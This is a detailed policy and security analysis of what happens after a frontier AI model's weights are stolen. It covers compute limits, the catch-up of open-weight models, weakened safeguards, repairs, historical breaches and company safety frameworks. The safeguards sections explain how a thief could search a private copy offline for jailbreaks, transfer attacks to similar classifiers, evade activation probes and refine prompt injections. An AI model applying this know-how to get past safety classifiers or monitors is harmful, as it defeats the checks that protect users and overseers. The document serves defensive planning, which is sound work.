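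Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight halves the memory the weights need, usually with a small loss of accuracy. This doubles the number of copies the thief can run but does not increase the number of tasks, unless the thief uses some of the saved space for working memory. Fewer copies with more working memory can do far more work, so the number of copies is a poor guide to how much a thief can do. All these figures are upper limits, because computing speed may limit the chips before memory does.

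Real installations are often larger than the minimum. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would fit on 20 of the 141-gigabyte chips at one byte per parameter. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026).

A patient thief could run the model without AI chips. Suppose it uses only 100 billion of its weights for each token, as models built from specialised sub-networks can, and an ordinary server reads its memory at 500 gigabytes a second. The server could then produce at most five tokens a second. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, allowed models up to 100 million tokens for each simulated attack on a company network. Writing that many tokens at five a second would take about 230 days. The actual time would be shorter because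 much of the total is text the model reads, which it processes faster. The server would still be poorly suited to long attacks, but it would be fast enough for asking the model a few questions about chemistry.

Serving the public takes far more hardware than running one copy. If a service has a million users and one in 20 is active at any moment, it has to handle 50,000 tasks at once, which takes about 8,700 chips at 24 chips per copy. A hacking group that wants 100 agents working at once needs only 24 chips.

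Training a successor takes even more computing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, speculatively estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of that size would take 191 days on 10,000 chips and more than 300 years on the 16 chips that can run a copy. The stolen model could still help someone build a successor by writing code and producing training examples, which both take much less computing.

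### How much hardware and software limit a thief

In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Interconnects newsletter's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argued that these limits are substantial. Its guess was that a model with eight trillion parameters would need about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at something like $10,000 a day, and might still be slow. It added that Anthropic's model probably relied on specially made tools and software. Many more people can download a file than can assemble all this, so on this view a leak would mostly strengthen attackers who are already skilled. Commey similarly says that for groups without the machines, a "downloadable" model is still far from a "usable" one. Chips may also become harder to rent. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's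 capacity to produce them.

The opposite view is that a serious attacker needs few resources. At the Interconnects estimate of about $100 per chip per day, the 32 older chips in the table would cost $3,200 a day. Software for running large models is already public, as are agent tools. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. AISI estimated that a full 100-million-token attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's models and $46 with GLM-5.2. These are prices from services that share their chips among many customers. A thief running a private copy also pays for the hours when the chips are idle, so each attack may cost much more.

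The second view is more convincing for states and well-funded gangs, and the first for everyone else. An intelligence service could easily afford to run one copy, and criminals who already steal cloud accounts may use chips that their victims pay for. But hardware still limits how many attacks they can run at once and how many customers they can serve.

If the weights are posted publicly, people without their own chips may soon be able to use the model too, because one operator can run it and sell them access. People can also make the model smaller. The same Epoch AI list includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less.

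It is hard to measure how much a thief loses without the developer's agent software. When GLM-5.2 stalled partway through AISI's simulated attack, the researchers could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. If the problem was planning, better agent software might get a model further without any change to its weights.

### When open-weight models will catch up

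How long a stolen model's advantage lasts depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) gives the most recent measurement. For each open-weight model, it counts the days since a publicly available closed-weight model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

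By 3 December, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, a count that grows by one each day until a better open-weight model appears. The lag at release is a better guide to how long a stolen model stays ahead, because it measures how long the public waited for a given level of ability.

Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026, slightly longer than in October 2025. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found a lag of about 4.4 months when it compared the length of tasks that models can complete. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, estimated in April that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

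In hacking, AISI found that open-weight models lagged closed-weight models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry later found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed-weight models from six to seven months earlier. The developer should use the gap measured for the stolen model's most dangerous ability.

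Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows how quickly an exclusive lead can shrink. In June 2026, two months after its announcement, Uren (2026) argued prematurely in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight progress had already overtaken the debate about restricting it. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was still significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models. By the end of September, however, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. They wrote for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and the similar ability they described does not necessarily mean the two models are equally skilled. Still, a copy of Mythos Preview stolen in April would have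 given its thief a nearly unique tool for about five months.

These gaps are measured from a closed model's public release, so the time between a theft and the arrival of an open-weight equivalent also depends on the date of the theft. Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 September and loses its weights on 1 November. With a gap of two to eight months, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between the day of the theft and 1 May. If the stolen model is unreleased, the developer has to add to the gap the time until some company publicly releases a comparable model. Raschka notes that companies may reach these scores privately well before then.

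Organisations racing to fix their software should plan for the shortest gap in the range, because after that anyone may have the ability. The developer should keep looking for the stolen copy until at least the end of the longest gap. Both dates assume that companies keep publishing strong models, which a change in law or business strategy could stop.

### What a theft does to the case for withholding

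Developers often keep weights secret to delay harmful use while defenders prepare. Commey built a mathematical model to study whom this delays. Sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders both look for a substitute for the withheld model, which they might build, steal, distil or download as a foreign release. Each group's chance of succeeding in any short period is constant, with a yearly rate of λ_S for adversaries and λ_D for defenders, so its average wait in years is one divided by its rate.

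The model counts later years for less than earlier ones, using a discount rate ρ. A group with rate λ can then expect this much discounted time with a substitute:

A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

A side's discounted time with the capability, A, rises with λ, the yearly rate at which it obtains the capability. Withholding therefore gives adversaries more of this time than defenders exactly when adversaries' rate, λ_S, is greater than defenders' rate, λ_D. Commey's illustrative values are 0.95 for adversaries, 0.70 for defenders and 0.35 for the discount rate, ρ. The average waits are then about 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders, and adversaries have the capability for 0.18 more discounted years.

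Theft removes the thief's wait for the model, which raises A, the thief's discounted years of access, to its maximum of 1/ρ, or 2.86 years. With Commey's numbers, the thief's advantage over defenders grows from 0.18 to 0.95 discounted years. The longer defenders go without a comparable model, the larger this advantage becomes.

Whether to publish the weights is a separate question. Commey measures the overall welfare of each policy as

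W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

where b is the benefit of access at time t, H is the expected harm, and I is a one-time loss to allow for the fact that nobody can recall published weights. Harm grows with the adversaries' lead over defenders. It also includes misuse by opportunists, less capable attackers who would use a public model but could not get a substitute themselves. Defenders' strength depends partly on how many take part and how much protection each adds.

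Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for chosen defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and publication with almost no safeguards. Each is best for some values of the inputs. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, immediate publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% and controlled access in 18.3%. Widening the input ranges raised controlled access's share to 32.3%, and narrowing them lowered it to 7.7%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not the probability that a policy is right.

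Commey also considers a state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding then does nothing to reduce that state's capability. Publication with safeguards is better than controlled access if

Δb + Δh_D − Δm > ρΔI

Δb is the extra general benefit per year, Δh_D is the harm that better-equipped defenders prevent, Δm is the extra opportunistic misuse, and ΔI is the extra irreversible loss. The state's own attacks cancel out because they are the same under both policies.

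The result strengthens the argument for giving more defenders controlled access to the model, which helps close the gap with the thief without giving opportunists the same capability. It does not justify publishing a model that one state has stolen, because opportunists would gain almost the full capability while the state would gain nothing. If the weights are already public, withholding the model can no longer prevent most of the harm it once could have.

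Giving chosen defenders early access to a model is less useful once the model has been stolen. With Commey's baseline values, defenders with a year's head start have about a 70% chance of putting protections in place before a sophisticated adversary gets a substitute. The chance is zero against a thief who already has the model, but the head start can still work against everyone else if the thief keeps the model private.

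Some of the model's assumptions fit a theft badly. It treats each group's search for a substitute as independent, but one thief who posts the weights gives them to every group at once. It also treats access as all or nothing, although a thief with 16 chips and a thief with 10,000 can do very different amounts of harm. And it leaves out the risk that chosen defenders leak the weights, which grows with each new recipient if the developer gives them the weights instead of hosted access.

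## Safeguards on the public service that the theft weakens

After a theft, the developer usually keeps serving the same model to its customers. The thief can search a private copy for inputs that get past the model's protections, with no query limits, no logs and no account to lose, and then use the successful ones on the public service.

A thief who can run the model privately has less need of the public service but may still have reasons to attack it. Some thieves will have too few chips to do much work with their own copy. Others may sell or publish a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and people who never had the weights can then use it. The developer's other customers are also at risk, because many companies run agents on hosted models to process emails, web pages and documents that strangers wrote. An instruction hidden in one of these texts,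 known as a prompt injection, can hijack the agent. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) mentions leaks of sensitive information as one possible result. A thief with the weights can test prompt injections on the stolen copy and revise them until they work reliably.

How much protection remains depends on what each safeguard relied on and on which files the intruder copied.

| Safeguard | What it relied on | After theft of the model's weights | If the thief also has the safeguard's own files |
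|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Attackers having to search through the live service | Fail against a skilled thief | No change, since refusals are part of the weights |
| Separate classifiers | Secret weights and limited feedback | Survive, if they differ enough from the stolen model | Fail until replaced |
| Classifiers that use the model's internal activity | Attackers being unable to calculate that activity | Weaken badly | Fail |
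| Rate limits and bans | A search taking many live requests | Weaken | Only limit the volume of abuse |
| Output watermarks | A secret key, and one source for the model's text | Weaken | Fail until the key changes |
| Hidden test material | Attackers not knowing the questions | Survives | Fails as a test of the safeguards |

### Refusals and the value of the exact weights

Someone with a model's weights can calculate how each small change to an input affects the answer, and can use this to steer a search for jailbreaks. Someone without them sees only the final answers. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, measured how much the weights help. They took eight open-weight chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights each and fine-tuned every one for five ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and programming. They then tried to make the fine-tuned models answer 100 harmful requests. Averaging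 their results over the eight models gives these success rates:

| What the attacker has | Search method | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model under attack | Guided by the model's gradients | 50% |
| The exact model under attack | Evolutionary | 60% |
| Only the original it came from | Guided by the model's gradients | 22% |
| Only the original it came from | Evolutionary | 37% |
| The original and some of its other descendants | Tan and colleagues' own method | 76% |
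| None of these | Four general methods | 6% to 17% |

Having the exact model more than doubled the attackers' success with the gradient method. A thief has this advantage if the developer is still serving the stolen checkpoint. Tan and colleagues used a newer and stronger method in the test that produced the 76%, so that figure does not show that less access is better. A thief could combine a strong method with the exact weights. All the models were small, so the percentages are a poor guide to a frontier model, but the order of the results probably holds.

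The developer may lose less here than these figures suggest, because refusals were already easy to get around. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) got past the refusals of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 with a simple jailbreak that a person had found. They needed an automated search only for the classifiers. A service that relied on refusals alone was therefore vulnerable before the theft. For a service with classifiers, it matters much more whether the thief has those too.

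### Classifiers that the thief does not have

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a written list of allowed and forbidden uses, which it calls a constitution. A language model uses the list to generate thousands of example conversations, and Anthropic trains a smaller model to tell the allowed ones from the forbidden ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a design in which one classifier checks the request and another checks the answer as the main model produces it. A copy of the main model includes neither classifier.

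An attacker can still search for the classifiers' weaknesses through the live service. The UK AI Security Institute's team under Davies did this while learning only whether the service had blocked each request. The search took about 660,000 requests and $330 against Anthropic's classifiers, and about 800,000 requests and $210 against OpenAI's input classifier. Those costs are too low to deter an attacker, although the method took months to develop. The larger obstacle is that the search sets off many alarms. The researchers used accounts that were exempt from bans, and they note that repeated alarms would probably get an ordinary account banned. Much of the protection that seems to come from the classifiers therefore comes from the bans, which work only if the attacker has to search through the live service.

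McKenzie and colleagues tested how well an attacker can do without developing the attack on the public service. They protected an open-weight model with one classifier for requests and another for answers, which reduced a standard attack's success on plainly harmful requests to 0%. They then attacked the system one layer at a time. They succeeded 71% of the time when they could send it requests and see which layer blocked each one, and 33% of the time when they prepared the attack on a substitute system with different classifiers. Preparing the second attack took 15 hours of computing on one chip instead of 507 hours, and using it took only 40 live requests for each harmful question. The second attack would fail against classifiers that check an answer while the model is still writing it, as Anthropic's do.

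The researchers did not test a thief with the real model and a substitute for its classifiers, so neither figure measures that thief's success rate. A private copy of the model should help, because an attack on the answer classifier has to work through the model's own answer, and the thief can practise getting that answer offline. Disguises that get past a classifier often make the model much less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack that disguised the request and the answer, but only to 49% under another. The thief can measure this loss for many jailbreaks on the private copy and keep the ones that cause the least.

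An attack that works well on one classifier may fail on another with very different internals. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes an attack on classifiers that check images. It succeeded 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the classifier it was designed for, and 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on others. The paper attributes this gap to the different components the classifiers use to turn images into numbers. The attack made safe images look unsafe, so the result is only indirect evidence about attacks that hide harmful text.

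Developers often build classifiers from their own models, which makes the classifiers more similar to the models they protect than they need to be. Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned some of theirs from Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are smaller relatives of the models they protect. This similarity can be a problem. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 10,329 attack prompts and 20 open-weight models. The more alike two models were in how they represented ordinary text, the better a prompt's strength against one predicted its success against the other. Training one model on another's harmless answers made them more alike and helped attacks carry over. These were chat models, and classifiers may behave differently, but the developer should still check whether it fine-tuned any of its classifiers from the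 stolen model or trained them on that model's outputs.

If the thief also has the classifier's weights, they can run the whole search offline and see the exact score for every attempt without setting off the developer's alarms. The constitution and the example conversations are also worth protecting, because someone who has them can train a close imitation of the classifier. After the theft, investigators should check whether the intruder reached those files, even if the classifier itself was on another system.

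### Classifiers that use the model's internal activity

To save computing, developers also use probes, very small classifiers that work on the numbers a model calculates internally while it processes text. Cunningham and colleagues give the basic form as

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of the model's internal numbers at one point in the text, W is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ turns the result into a probability p that the exchange is harmful. Running a probe takes almost no extra compute because the model already calculates ψ.

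Before the theft, outsiders knew neither ψ nor the probe. A thief with the model's weights can calculate ψ for any text, so only the probe's parameters, W and b, remain secret. The thief can also train a substitute probe on their own examples. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) cites earlier research in which attackers with white-box access reliably hid unsafe content from probes. Those attacks normally require the probe itself, and an attack developed on a substitute might not transfer perfectly. It is still more likely to transfer than an attack developed on a separate classifier, because both probes take the same ψ as input.

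The way Anthropic arranges its classifiers could make this worse. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for public use, a probe screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. An attack that evades the first probe never reaches the separate classifier. The developer can fix this by using a separate classifier for the first check, but that takes more computing. Two stages without probes need about eight times as much as the version with probes, and running one large classifier on all traffic needs more than 40 times as much.

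These multiples apply to a very small cost. The previous generation of classifiers added about 23% to the cost of running the model, and the large classifier cost about 50% more than that, adding roughly 35%. On that basis, the version with probes adds less than 1%, and the two-stage version without them adds 6% or 7%. These estimates are rough because the figures come from different systems, but a developer could probably afford to do without probes for as long as it serves the stolen model.

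Earlier test results for the service are now out of date. Testers working from outside, without the weights, spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's newer system and did not find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole field of harmful questions. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that the AI Security Institute's testers took several hours to find a universal jailbreak, about 40 times as long as in earlier tests. This is progress against casual misuse, but several hours is very little for a thief who can work in private for months.

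### Limits, watermarks and secret tests

Rate limits and bans remain useful after a theft. They restrict how much anyone can get out of the service, and they make it hard to search for weaknesses in a classifier that the thief does not have. Davies and colleagues recommend looking for patterns across many requests as well as checking each one. The developer should allow for a change in those patterns, because a thief who has rehearsed offline may send a few requests that all succeed instead of setting off thousands of alarms that would make the account easy to notice. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes slower monitoring that runs after the exchange and can use more computing power than the live classifiers. It cannot block an answer, but it may catch an attack that the live classifiers missed.

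A text watermark makes the service slightly favour some tokens over others, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. Anyone with the key can test a long enough passage for the pattern. The service normally adds the watermark while choosing tokens, so it is not in the weights and the thief's copy writes text without it. The thief can also calculate which tokens the model would have favoured without a watermark, compare them with the service's answers and learn something about the pattern. That might be enough to remove or forge the watermark. After the theft, a missing watermark is no longer good evidence that the text came from some other model. Watermarks never protected the model against jailbreaks, as Tan and colleagues' attack worked about as well on watermarked models as on unwatermarked ones.

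Developers keep some test questions and examples of attacks secret so that nobody can prepare for them. The weights normally reveal this material only if the developer trained the model on it by mistake. If the intruder also copied the test files, the questions still measure what a model knows, but they no longer show how well the service would withstand the intruder, who can choose attacks that the tests leave out.

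### Repairs, costs and delays

The developer can start by attacking its own service as the thief would. It has the classifiers as well as the weights, so it should be able to find many of the same weaknesses before the thief does. A few trusted outsiders could do this too, on the developer's machines so that no further copies of the weights leave its control. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, recommends testing safeguards both separately and together. Separate tests are especially useful after a theft because a strong classifier can hide a failure in the layer behind it.

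The times in this table are rough estimates, except the time for retraining a classifier, which is Anthropic's target for dealing with a newly discovered jailbreak (days to weeks).

| Repair | Time | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make all refusals look the same | Days | Honest users cannot tell why they were blocked | Attacks that need no live feedback |
| Tighten access to dangerous fields | Hours to days | Delays for legitimate researchers | Attacks through verified accounts |
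| Change watermark keys | Days | Keeping old keys to check old text | Further study of the new pattern |
| Write new secret tests | Weeks | Specialists' time | Weaknesses the tests do not cover |
| Retrain existing classifiers | Days to weeks | Computing, and possibly more false alarms | Weaknesses from the model they were built on |
| Build classifiers from an unrelated model | Weeks to months | Training, testing and higher running costs | Weaknesses in the main model |
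| Move users to an existing model with different weights | Days to weeks | Often a weaker model, which customers must test again | Jailbreaks that work on many models |
| Train a new model from scratch | Months | A frontier training run | The thief's use of the old one |
| Withdraw the stolen model | Hours | Its revenue and everything customers built on it | The thief's use of it |

Making refusals look alike takes little work because it mainly involves changing messages. McKenzie and colleagues found that users could see which layer of the Claude Opus 4 service had blocked a request, and that attackers could work this out for GPT-5. They suggest always giving the same kind of refusal and running every check even after one has blocked the request, so that the response time doesn't reveal which layer blocked it. This helps most against the attack that succeeded 71% of the time, which depended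 on knowing which layer to work on next.

Access rules need early attention because some customers are exempt from the classifiers. Anthropic lets vetted organisations with a legitimate need, such as some scientific work, bypass certain classifier actions, and reserves the right to turn the classifiers back on. An intruder with stolen credentials for one of these accounts would not need a jailbreak to get past the classifiers. The developer could suspend the exemptions for a few days, confirm who is using each account and then restore them one at a time, though legitimate users such as biologists would lose some working time.

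To strengthen a classifier, Anthropic has a language model write many variations on a known attack and trains the classifier on them. This works well against attacks of the same kind but less well against new kinds, so the developer will have to repeat it as its testers find more. The developer also has to update the classifier everywhere it serves the model, including on other companies' cloud platforms, because an attacker can use any platform that still runs the old version.

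Rushing this work could block many innocent requests. The earlier classifiers refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, while the system that Cunningham and colleagues built flagged 0.05%. For a service with 10 million exchanges a day, those rates would mean 38,000 and 5,000 daily interruptions. The developer may have to accept the higher rate for a while in fields such as virology, but could avoid it elsewhere by applying the stricter settings only to dangerous subjects.

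The replacement could also use a better design. Cunningham and colleagues compared an older pair of classifiers, one that checks requests and one that checks answers alone, with a single classifier that checks the answer together with the request. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the pair and two in 226,000 on the single classifier, about half the rate. A two-stage version had the same low rate, although experts working outside the bounty programme still found universal jailbreaks for it. McKenzie and colleagues advise against publishing a classifier or a close relative of it, and suggest building it from a private model or training it on private data. A company whose main model has been stolen would need to use a model or data that the thief does not have.

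### Why light fine-tuning may not be enough

Tan and colleagues' results suggest that training the hosted model further, so that it differs from the stolen copy, helps only slightly. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a kind that needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. Their attack worked as well or slightly better against models trained the second way. Further training with human feedback, which developers often use to make models refuse harmful requests, lowered the attack's success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points, but the attack still succeeded 54% to 76% of the time, depending on the model. Storing the weights with less precision made little difference.

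Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour but leaves most of its internal representation of text intact, so an input that gets the original model to comply instead of refusing will often have a similar effect on its fine-tuned versions. Tan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the original model's internal representations to predict which jailbreaks would also work on the fine-tuned versions. They used the same information to build a defence that made their own attack less successful, but a thief may use a different attack.

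This evidence is limited because the fine-tuned models had learned ordinary tasks, and nobody had trained them specifically to resist the attacks that worked on the original. A developer who did that would probably do better, at least against attacks it had already found. Its model would also be far larger than the ones tested.

Switching to an unrelated model is a stronger repair, but an incomplete one. Tan and colleagues' method often succeeded more than 60% of the time even when the attacked model came from a different original. An older model from the same developer may share training data and methods with the stolen one, so it could be more similar to it than another company's model would be. Training a new model would take much longer. By the earlier estimate for a GPT-5-scale run, a developer with 100,000 chips would need about 19 days for the main run alone, before safety training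 and tests. In the first weeks, relying on secret, unrelated classifiers is therefore safer than relying on changes to the main model.

### RSA's stolen login secrets

RSA, an American security company, sold SecurID tokens, small devices that show a new login code every 60 seconds. Each token calculates its codes from a secret number called a seed. According to The Register's *Stolen RSA data used to hack defense contractor* (2011), about 40 million people used SecurID to log in to their employers' networks. On 17 March 2011, RSA announced that intruders had stolen information about SecurID.

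RSA would not say exactly what the thieves had taken, and critics suspected that it included some or all of the seeds. A thief with the seeds would still have to match a seed to its user and get that user's separate password. Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks* quotes the company as "confident that the information extracted does not enable a successful direct attack" on its customers.

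In May, intruders attacked the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. Officials told the *New York Times* that the intruders had used some of the information stolen from RSA, along with other techniques, to piece together a contractor's login. Lockheed says it noticed the intrusion in time to protect its important data. RSA confirmed on 2 June, 77 days after its first announcement, that the stolen information had contributed to the attack.

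After the hack, Lockheed replaced 45,000 tokens, reset every user's password and added another check for people logging in from outside, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. RSA also offered new tokens to other customers, but only to those protecting intellectual property and corporate networks, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). Infosecurity Magazine's *EMC spends $66 million to clean up RSA SecureID* reports that EMC, RSA's parent company, had spent that sum on replacement tokens and on monitoring customers' transactions by the time it reported its second-quarter results in July. In October, RSA's chairman, Coviello, told Congress in his *Written Testimony* (2011) that the company knew of only one attack that had used the stolen information.

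A model developer could easily repeat RSA's mistake. The stolen data was not enough to log in, and RSA treated the missing pieces as protection, but the attackers found them elsewhere. A developer whose classifiers are still secret is in a similar position and should start replacing the weaker ones before it sees an attack. Lockheed's own monitoring may have prevented much worse damage, which is a good reason to strengthen monitoring while the slower repairs are under way.

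The comparison holds for watermark keys and classifiers, which a developer can replace as RSA replaced tokens, but not for the model itself. Once a customer had new tokens, the old seeds were useless against that customer, and they had no other use. A stolen model remains useful to the thief after the developer has replaced it.

### F5's stolen source code

F5 makes BIG-IP, a line of products that many large organisations use to direct and protect their network traffic. On 9 August 2025, F5 discovered that intruders had been in its systems for a long time and had taken some of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet fixed or announced. Like a stolen model, the code let them search offline for weaknesses in a product that customers were still using.

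F5 disclosed the theft on 15 October, after the US Justice Department had allowed it to delay the announcement. It published fixes for 44 flaws the same day, and also changed the certificates and keys that prove an update comes from F5. The American cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal bodies to update the main affected products by 22 October. F5 said it knew of no attacks that used the undisclosed flaws, and outside security firms found no sign that the intruders had altered its software.

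F5's delay gave it time to prepare the fixes, but for more than two months its customers were unaware of flaws that the thieves knew about. A model developer faces the same choice about whether to delay disclosure if it finds a serious jailbreak in its stolen model. It can usually keep the delay much shorter, because it does not have to wait for thousands of customers to install a fix.

Fixes are less reliable for a model than for ordinary software. F5's engineers could find a faulty piece of code, correct it and test that the attack no longer worked. A jailbreak exploits behaviour that is spread across billions of weights, so there is no single fault to correct. Retraining may block one attack but leave a slightly different one working. The thief can keep looking for that variant on the stolen copy, which shares most of its weaknesses with the repaired model.

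## Revising safety arguments and release decisions

After repairing the filters, the developer still has to decide whether to keep offering the model. Developers often justify a release with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. A theft makes one of the argument's premises false, so the conclusion no longer follows, even if the hosted service works as before.

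### A safety case without its security premise

A simple safety case for a hosted model might read:

1. Without safeguards, the model could help someone cause a catastrophe.
2. Filters and account checks stop users of the hosted service from getting that help.
3. Security stops anyone from taking the weights and running the model without the filters.
4. Therefore the risk from the model is acceptable.

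The second and third premises cover the two ways to access the model, and a confirmed theft invalidates the third. The other premises still support the narrower claim that people who can use only the hosted service are unlikely to get help from it in causing a catastrophe. Even for that claim, the developer needs new evidence, because it tested its filters against people who could not practice attacks on a private copy of the model.

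Nothing in the argument now limits what the thief can do. The developer could try to show, with evidence it can gather itself, that the model is too weak to help cause a catastrophe even after determined fine-tuning. That would make the first premise false and the others unnecessary. The developer could also argue that the thief has no wish to cause mass harm, or that defenders will be ready in time, but both claims depend on people it does not control. If it cannot support any of these claims, it no longer has a safety case for the model's total risk.

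The developer should estimate the risk from its service separately from the risk from the stolen copy, because changes to the service mainly affect the first. Suppose, for illustration, that the service has a 0.1% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe and the stolen copy has a 1% chance. Withdrawing the service would lower the total from about 1.1% to 1%. A company that had promised to serve the model only while total risk stayed below 0.5% would have to withdraw it, but the remaining risk would still be twice the limit.

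Companies differ on which risk they count. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) assesses safeguards by how much the planned release raises the likelihood of harm, which is closer to the first number. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers severe harm from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of its models, which seems to include harm from a copy stolen from storage.

Many safety cases never depended on security stopping every thief. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its main security standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chemical and biological dangers it had in mind required many people to be able to use a model without safeguards, and a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause that than a theft. This reasoning holds up fairly well if one government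 steals the model and keeps it secret, but it fails if the thief posts the weights, because many people can then use the model without safeguards.

Google similarly accepts moderate security for biology because the groups that would gain most from a model's help are unlikely to be able to steal it, but those groups could still get the model if the thief passed it on. For hacking, Google argues that defenders could respond to a theft with automated defences and other adaptations. Defenders can do that only if they know about the theft, so a company that relies on this argument and then doesn't disclose the theft further undermines its own safety case.

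### What company policies require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its own rules for dangerous capabilities, while its Frontier Governance Framework explains how it complies with Californian and European law. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of its policy. None of these documents, or those of Anthropic and Google, requires a pause after a confirmed theft.

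| Policy | New assessment | Pause | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Nothing explicit; regular risk reports, every three to six months, cover security | Nothing explicit; would "strongly consider" pausing to improve safety | Nothing explicit; the next regular report, possibly with redactions |
| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | Nothing explicit; incidents may lead to a revised safety case | Nothing explicit | Aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses a material, unmitigated public risk |
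| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Nothing explicit; reviews safeguards that seem not to be working | Nothing explicit; halts development of Critical models until it has set standards for protecting them | Nothing explicit |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, for models under EU law, if a serious incident undermines the basis for accepting the risk | Nothing explicit; does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high | Updates its report on the model, and tells authorities where the law requires it |
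| Meta, version 2 | Implied by its duty to update reports | Nothing explicit; continues development only if catastrophic risk is acceptable | Prompt update after a major incident that changes the risk assessment |

Anthropic's policy comes closest to naming theft. It recommends that developers of models able to help with chemical or biological weapons make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through the product or "via theft of model weights". After a theft, a developer could no longer base that argument on security. However, this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own. It promises extra analyses between its regular reports in two situations, both involving a model that is more capable or riskier than earlier ones, so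 if a theft happened the day after a report came out, Anthropic could wait up to six months to publish a formal analysis of it without breaking its policy.

Google's definition of misuse includes harm that people cause with "deployed or exfiltrated models", so theft is within its policy's scope. The policy's rules for repeating a capability assessment apply when a new version of a model has gained abilities. They do not address a theft, which gives someone new access to the same abilities.

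OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar gap. It requires OpenAI to reassess a model after a significant change in how the company deploys it, and gives releasing the weights as an example. A theft also puts a copy beyond OpenAI's control, but it is not a deployment by OpenAI, so the company could argue that the rule does not apply. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the broader criticism that the sections on safeguards set no required level of assurance. Without one, it is hard to say how much a theft would have to weaken the evidence before OpenAI had to act. These rules may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it.

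A more useful idea in the Frontier Governance Framework is that when OpenAI accepts a model's risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. Theft of the weights is an obvious condition to include. A company that had already written down this condition and its planned response would find it harder to decide after a theft that it made no difference.

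Meta already treats a move from closed to open release as a reason to update its assessment. Its testers assume that attackers can only send requests to a closed model but can also train an open one further, and for open models they try to raise the dangerous abilities themselves. After a theft, Meta could apply these open-release tests to the stolen model. Its standard for refusals would be of little use in assessing the copy. For one set of biology questions, that standard requires at least 80% refusals or safe answers in ordinary use and 40% under attack.

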